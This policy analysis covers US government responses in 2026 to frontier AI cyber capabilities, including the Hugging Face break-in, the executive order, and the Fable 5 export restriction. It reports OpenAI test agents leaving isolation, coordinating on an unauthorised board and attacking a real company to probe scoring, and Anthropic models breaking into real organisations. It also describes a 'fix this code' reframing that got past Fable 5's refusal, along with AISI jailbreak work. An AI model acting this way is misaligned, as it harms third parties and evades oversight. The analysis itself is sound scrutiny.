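From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the leading website for sharing open-weight models. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened.

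The agents had been taking part in an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

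Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. Safeguards that block requests about hacking may well stop attackers, but they can also block victims, who ask much the same questions.

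Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April, the month Anthropic announced that it would restrict Mythos Preview to keep it from attackers.

None of this shows that hostile states are harmless. The Hugging Face case strengthens the claim that AI agents are dangerous, because the agents broke into a real technology company's systems rather than simulated ones. But it is a poor argument for sorting users by nationality or loyalty. No one had to steal OpenAI's model or deceive the company to get access to it, and any plausible list of trusted organisations would have included OpenAI. Properly isolating the agents, monitoring them and having outsiders inspect the test setup might have prevented the break-in.

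A government could require all of these measures, but its reason would be that developers sometimes lose control of their own systems. It would need to apply the same rules to every company, including the most patriotic American ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

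The July figure is a range because AISI measured capability in two ways. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched a model that was almost 7 months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer attack simulations than short tasks. CAISI (2026) likewise found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from February in its cyber capabilities, but one from the previous December in its overall capabilities. A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead, even for one model.

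Newer estimates are similar. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that, on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores about where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, Haigh estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months and said that open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027, without suggesting that anything would stop them.

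The history of Mythos Preview is a more concrete test. In late September, less than six months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so an independent comparison would be better. But even if this comparison is wrong, users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

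Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show that how GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the skill measured. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on a test of building working attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Defenders can benefit from a model that is good at finding flaws even if it is mediocre at exploiting them. If open models usually catch up at finding flaws before they catch up at exploiting them, the public will have a useful defensive tool for a while before it has an equally good offensive one.

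Open models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, compared with about $85 with the older closed models they roughly matched. When open models catch up, attackers may be able to afford many more attempts.

These figures measure the time until the public can download a model, not how long a hostile government has to wait. The company that built the model has it earlier. Z.ai, for instance, said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations. Any government that can compel a company to hand over a model could have it before the release, and a model from a government's own secret project would not appear in the figures at all. The open-weight lag is therefore a better guide to what criminals can get than to what the Chinese state can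 get.

### What is a head start worth?

Most of the lag between closed and open models would exist without any government control, because frontier companies have so far reached each new level of ability before anyone has published a model that matches it. The government can restrict access to the closed model so that most attackers have to wait until an open model catches up. If it does nothing and the company sells the model to everyone, attackers can use it on the first day.

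Distillation is a partial exception. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, blocking their access could lengthen the lag. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how quickly they would have progressed without those answers.

The lag helps defenders only as far as they use it to repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but that figure does not measure how many have been repaired. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer only if a repair reaches its computers before an attacker does.

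A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose defenders know about a fixed set of flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open to attack is 0.5 raised to the power *t/h*. The repair speeds below are hypothetical, and the two waiting times are the ends of AISI's range for July 2026.

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Share left after 4 months | Share left after 7 months |
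|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | about 9% |
| 6 months | about 63% | about 45% |

If repairs are slow, nearly half of the flaws remain when the open model arrives, even after the longer wait. Defenders would need a year to cut that share to 25%, which faster repairs achieve in four months.

The table also shows that stricter control can be worse. If a government restricts a model to a handful of organisations, it might keep the model from attackers for 7 months but leave so few people working on repairs that halving the flaws takes 6 months. About 45% of the flaws would then remain when attackers get the model. If the government admits many more defenders, the model might leak after only 4 months, but if repairs go three times as fast, only 25% of the flaws would remain. Real numbers could easily favour the stricter policy, but a government cannot assume that the tightest list of users gives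 the most protection.

Delaying defenders' access at the beginning also leaves more flaws unrepaired. If control holds attackers off for 4 months but defenders get the model a month late, defenders have 3 months to make repairs. With fast repairs, about 35% of the flaws would remain, rather than 25%. An official review that keeps a model from defenders while attackers' alternatives continue to improve can use up much of the time it was meant to provide.

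The calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the last flaws are as easy to repair as the first, but the last ones tend to be in old equipment that nobody maintains. It also leaves out new flaws, both those that programmers introduce all the time and those that better models will find in code that seemed sound. An attacker may need only one flaw, and if there were 10,000 to begin with, even the most favourable figure in the table, 9%, would leave about 900.

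Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users install it, because it shows them where to look for the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet sent to users in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find many flaws quickly but distribute the fixes slowly may therefore temporarily put users who have not yet received them at greater risk. Haigh advised British organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days.

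AI can speed up the repairs too. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ended in August 2025, seven teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws and repaired 43 of those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Today's models could presumably do better. But someone still has to check that each repair doesn't break anything and get it installed, and a faster model doesn't help much with that.

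Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access works only in the short term, and that the people who repair software often cannot keep up with the reports they already receive. But it accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. These judgements are compatible because a few months' delay is useful to those who have the staff, money and authority to fix software in that time.

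In biology, a few months might be enough to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders but probably not to develop and stockpile new vaccines, so a temporary head start would do little good there. In cybersecurity, defenders have to start again with each new model. The repairs they made with Mythos Preview will not cover any further flaws the Astra models can find, and Haigh estimates that they have until some time in 2027 to deal with those.

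## How have warnings about adversaries changed policy?

American policy on frontier models changed direction twice between 2023 and 2026. Officials cited China more than any other rival throughout, so fear of China cannot explain the changes by itself. Each time, someone with a particular warning had to persuade someone with the power to act, and the resulting policy did not always match the warning.

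### From Biden's order to Trump's action plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies training the largest models to tell the government they were doing so and to share their safety test results. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the order discussed regulation far more than military matters. Its main requirement for developers nevertheless had a national-security basis.

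President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The next month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

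In July 2025, the White House published an AI action plan that centred on beating China, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). The same day, Trump signed orders to promote exports of American AI and speed up the building of data centres, with an emphasis on easing regulation. Less than a year before Mythos Preview, the administration was responding to competition with China by reducing rules.

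### Mythos Preview reaches the White House

Anthropic warned officials about Mythos Preview before it told the public on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the company briefed the Commerce Department, senior federal officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, received access to the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Cyber Daily also reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found had not yet been fixed.

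The company that issued this warning had a product to sell, and its relations with the Pentagon had collapsed earlier in the year, but the warning still persuaded the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos that month, according to AP's *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Amodei went to the White House on 17 April, and by then the White House wanted wider access to the model for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The government first responded by alerting defenders and asking for the model, without restricting anyone.

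Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts considered fears of unfettered hacking overstated. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico report, based on anonymous White House sources, that the administration was split into three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI "czar", favoured innovation. A camp led by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

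Some of Trump's political allies went further. In May, more than 60 of them asked him for mandatory testing and government approval of advanced models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). They included Steve Bannon, a former Trump official who had spent more than a year warning the president's supporters about job losses from AI. In their letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon petitions Trump to review new AI models before their release*, they wrote that no private company should have "unilateral authority" to deploy, without proper evaluation, technologies that could profoundly affect national security. In that passage, they were citing national security to ask for protection from American companies.

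### The signing abandoned on 21 May

The White House then prepared an executive order that broadly followed the approach of Wiles and Bessent. Most of the draft told agencies to strengthen their own defences. It also invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before anyone else received them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The White House asked the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to attend the signing on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

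Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", and that the delayed AI executive order "could have been a blocker". Sacks had called him that morning and, according to an account relayed by Frazier and Rozenshtein, passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American development and let China take the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation".

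That source suggests that China may have been a public justification for a decision Trump wanted to make anyway. The source was anonymous and apparently not neutral, having dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". But people in the industry also had objections unrelated to Chinese competition. One asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in finding software flaws, since the draft gave it a leading role. The same person wondered whether a company that shared a model with Washington for 90 days could still show it to allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

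The concern about delay was reasonable. With open-weight models only months behind in cyber capabilities, a closed model that spent three months in review could lose much of its lead before reaching customers. However, its developer could keep training the next model during the review, and the draft also let it decline the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company taking part would release its model later than one that didn't. They think the delay is worthwhile, and call the order about as modest an intervention as the government could have written.

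Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed nearly the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, an analysis from the lobbying firm BGR (2026), finds only two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, said that Sacks perhaps "won the battle" but "lost the war", and thought the same general fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

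WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Trump approved the text once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. Competition with China was just as fierce on 2 June as on 21 May, but the burden on American companies and the balance of advice reaching the president had changed.

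### China as a reason for opposite policies

Opponents of the order cited China as a reason to leave American companies alone, while Hegseth's camp cited foreign adversaries as a reason to restrict their models. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, made both arguments in a letter on 13 May, published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He wrote that America must be the first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research. He also asked when the government should require companies to hand over their models, test results, and reports of incidents such as Chinese theft of a model's weights. He called this a "dual mandate" and warned against both a laissez-faire approach and heavy rules that would give up America's lead.

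Banks is consistent, because China could gain in two ways. It could get hold of American models, which is a reason to restrict them, and it could catch up while American companies wait for permission, which is a reason not to. To choose a policy, an official has to compare these dangers, for instance by asking how much harder a review would make theft or misuse and how many weeks it would delay progress. Trump gave no such comparison on 21 May, and Reuters noted that he did not specify which parts of the order he objected to.

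After the order, critics also cited China in arguing against the government's actions. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk-intelligence firm, warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written in August by a group of senators who wanted the government to take the security risks seriously, said that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. The letter argues for clearer rules rather than fewer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, treats China as an example to avoid. Beijing can veto the AI products its citizens use, and the institute fears that an American government with a similar power would extract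 concessions from companies and restrict speech.

Bessent hoped to negotiate with China. WIRED reports that the signing freed him to explore talks on a similar international framework, which had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. Banks rejected any grand bargain because he expected China to cheat. He proposed that Washington discuss a measure with Beijing only if it would be worth adopting at home even if China cheated. A testing requirement that protects American hospitals could meet that standard, but a mutual pause in development probably could not.

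### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions China. It uses the word "adversaries" once, for those who might exploit or steal American intellectual property. Much of it concerns cyber defence. Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritise protecting government networks, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA had to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including restricted models where appropriate.

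Section 3 covers the models themselves and gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure. They first had to develop classified tests to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

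The 30 days come before release to the partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a model could stay restricted for much longer than a month without anyone violating the order. The word "other" also makes the government a trusted partner, not only an inspector.

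The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody design a pathogen would fall outside it, even though the worst possible harm cited in the case for restriction is biological. Banks wrote again in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). He supported the order but asked agencies to consider AI that could improve itself without human help.

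Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, or any other required permission, for developing or releasing a model. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without an existing statute, which this order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. But the disclaimer limits only how Section 3 may be read. The order separately preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue under it.

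Floyd compares warnings with the actions that follow them. In this case, officials warned that hackers could use frontier AI models against critical infrastructure, and the order names small hospitals, banks and utilities as places that need help. But the order relies on money Congress had already provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, so it is unclear who would pay for it. The Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

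Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which focuses more on using AI than on restricting it. The warnings that justified keeping models from some users therefore also justified giving them to military and intelligence personnel. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable, and directs several agencies to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology.

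### A voluntary review with secret terms

The administration began to influence releases before it had finished the procedure. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

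The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse the government's request after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the result a de facto licensing regime. The delay was only 12 days, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company that needs a government's goodwill can find a request hard to refuse even if no law requires it to comply.

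Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that cancelling the order would leave officials to seek access to models case by case, with no stable rules. Signing the order did not prevent this, as the GPT-5.6 request came more than a month before the deadline for the framework meant to govern such reviews.

The White House said it had finished the framework by that deadline, 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign that the framework would be published. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that his company had submitted its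 Astra model and found the process "productive". Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still not public on 13 October, which left it unclear which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that the review cannot certify any model as safe, since nobody knows how to do that yet, but that it gives the government a head start on what is coming, including new means of attack and defence, which a state would want to keep private. This is a plausible reason to hide the test questions and results, but a weaker reason to hide how a company applies or how long officials may take, because neither would help a foreign hacker. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* objects that nobody outside knows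 when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they run out. It calls for a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model by default.

Secrecy also favours companies that are already close to the government. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

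CAISI's own findings may also have become harder to see. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd asked the White House in June about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. If there was such an instruction, it did not cover all tests, because CAISI later published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### The September accord

By September, the most prominent warnings were about developers losing control of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow development. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

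On 29 September he nevertheless signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee both. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

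Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump just before the cancelled signing in May. If the reports are right, he also wrote the terms on which his own company would police itself in September.

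On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Its head, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force also has to consult consumers and religious groups.

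The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At its first meeting, in October, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). These topics cover a wider range of dangers than the June order does. But when the task force was new, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the accord, and reported that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

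On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. The timetable does not give the government power to stop a release, even if the auditor finds that the controls do not work.

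### How much did the framing matter?

New capabilities best explain why the administration acted in 2026. Its concern about China was already strong in July 2025, when that concern led to lighter regulation. Some voluntary testing existed, but officials began work on the June order's review procedure only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By withholding the model and giving private briefings, Anthropic made the new capability hard to ignore.

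Lobbying explains the details of the policy better than warnings about adversaries do. There was lobbying before the signing that was cancelled, and the industry had accepted a shorter review before the signing that went ahead. The accord deals with models that misbehave rather than with foreign spies because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had become public in July. It seems to be voluntary more because of Zuckerberg's draft and Trump's dislike of regulation than because of any assessment of what would prevent another break-in.

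Voters may also have influenced policy. AP reports that Trump's ambitions for AI had conflicted with public fears about jobs and electricity bills. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported in May that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI. Neither report shows that talk of foreign adversaries had shaped those views. An experiment could test this by asking two randomly chosen groups about the same government power and mentioning foreign adversaries to only one.

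The national-security framing probably had its greatest effect on who runs the review and who can see it. CAISI, part of a civilian department, already tested models under agreements with developers. The order could have built on that work in public, but it gave the decisive judgement to the NSA and classified the tests. The subject partly explains this, because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking. The Treasury's leading role is harder to explain that way, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest it may reflect Bessent's personal influence.

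Securitization theory fits these events only partly. The audience that had to accept the warning was essentially one man, who did so only after his advisers had cut the review to a third of its original length. The order disclaims any power to compel, so it is hardly an exceptional measure. The unpublished framework is closer to one, because officials can now influence the release of a commercial product under rules that the product's customers and most of its maker's competitors cannot read.

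## What happened when the US government restricted two models in June 2026?

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for releasing frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Most accounts of the days before the order, including this one, depend heavily on unnamed sources. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger there was.

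### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview with defenders since April. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release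 several times and the government had not objected.

That week, researchers at Amazon were testing Fable 5. They gave it code with known flaws and asked it to look for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did, which required finding the flaws first. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this account to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report.

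On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, who also said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

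One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

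The restriction allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, and the restriction also covered its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said it therefore had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

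### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, who met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

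On 26 June, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

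The version with fewer safeguards thus returned first. That order is understandable, because the department was now deciding who could be trusted with the model. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

On 30 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his letter, which makes no exception for particular countries or users. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after giving up its legal means of refusing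 them.

Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). That is a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

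### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who still advised Trump as chair of a science and technology council, gave the administration's fullest early account in a post on X the day after the shutdown. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions at a congressional hearing (S&P Global, 2026). The table compares their statements with Anthropic's account.

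| Question | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Sacks: it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Sacks: Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | A source at the company: it got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat |
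| What was the evidence? | Kessler: the government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call | Officials gave only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |

Anthropic has given much more detail than the administration about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Its second statement was a little less favourable to the company than its first, because it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had also tested other models, and three that it considered less capable (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

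In these tests, Anthropic was checking its own defence. Moussouris agreed with the company after reading the report, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter arguing similarly that models of this class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Sacks's alarming phrase about a cyber weapon doesn't identify anything the jailbroken model did that the others could not.

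Britain's AISI provides better evidence for the administration's side. Xander Davies, who leads its team of testers, posted that they had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful help. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said that his team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours, and that after two more days they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of a malicious task.

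Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is compatible with this. Anthropic also said it had not heard of a "concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result", which is harder to reconcile with Davies's post, unless "harmful result" means damage outside a test. The risk from Fable 5 may well have been greater than Amazon's report suggests. But there is no good evidence that AISI's work prompted the order.

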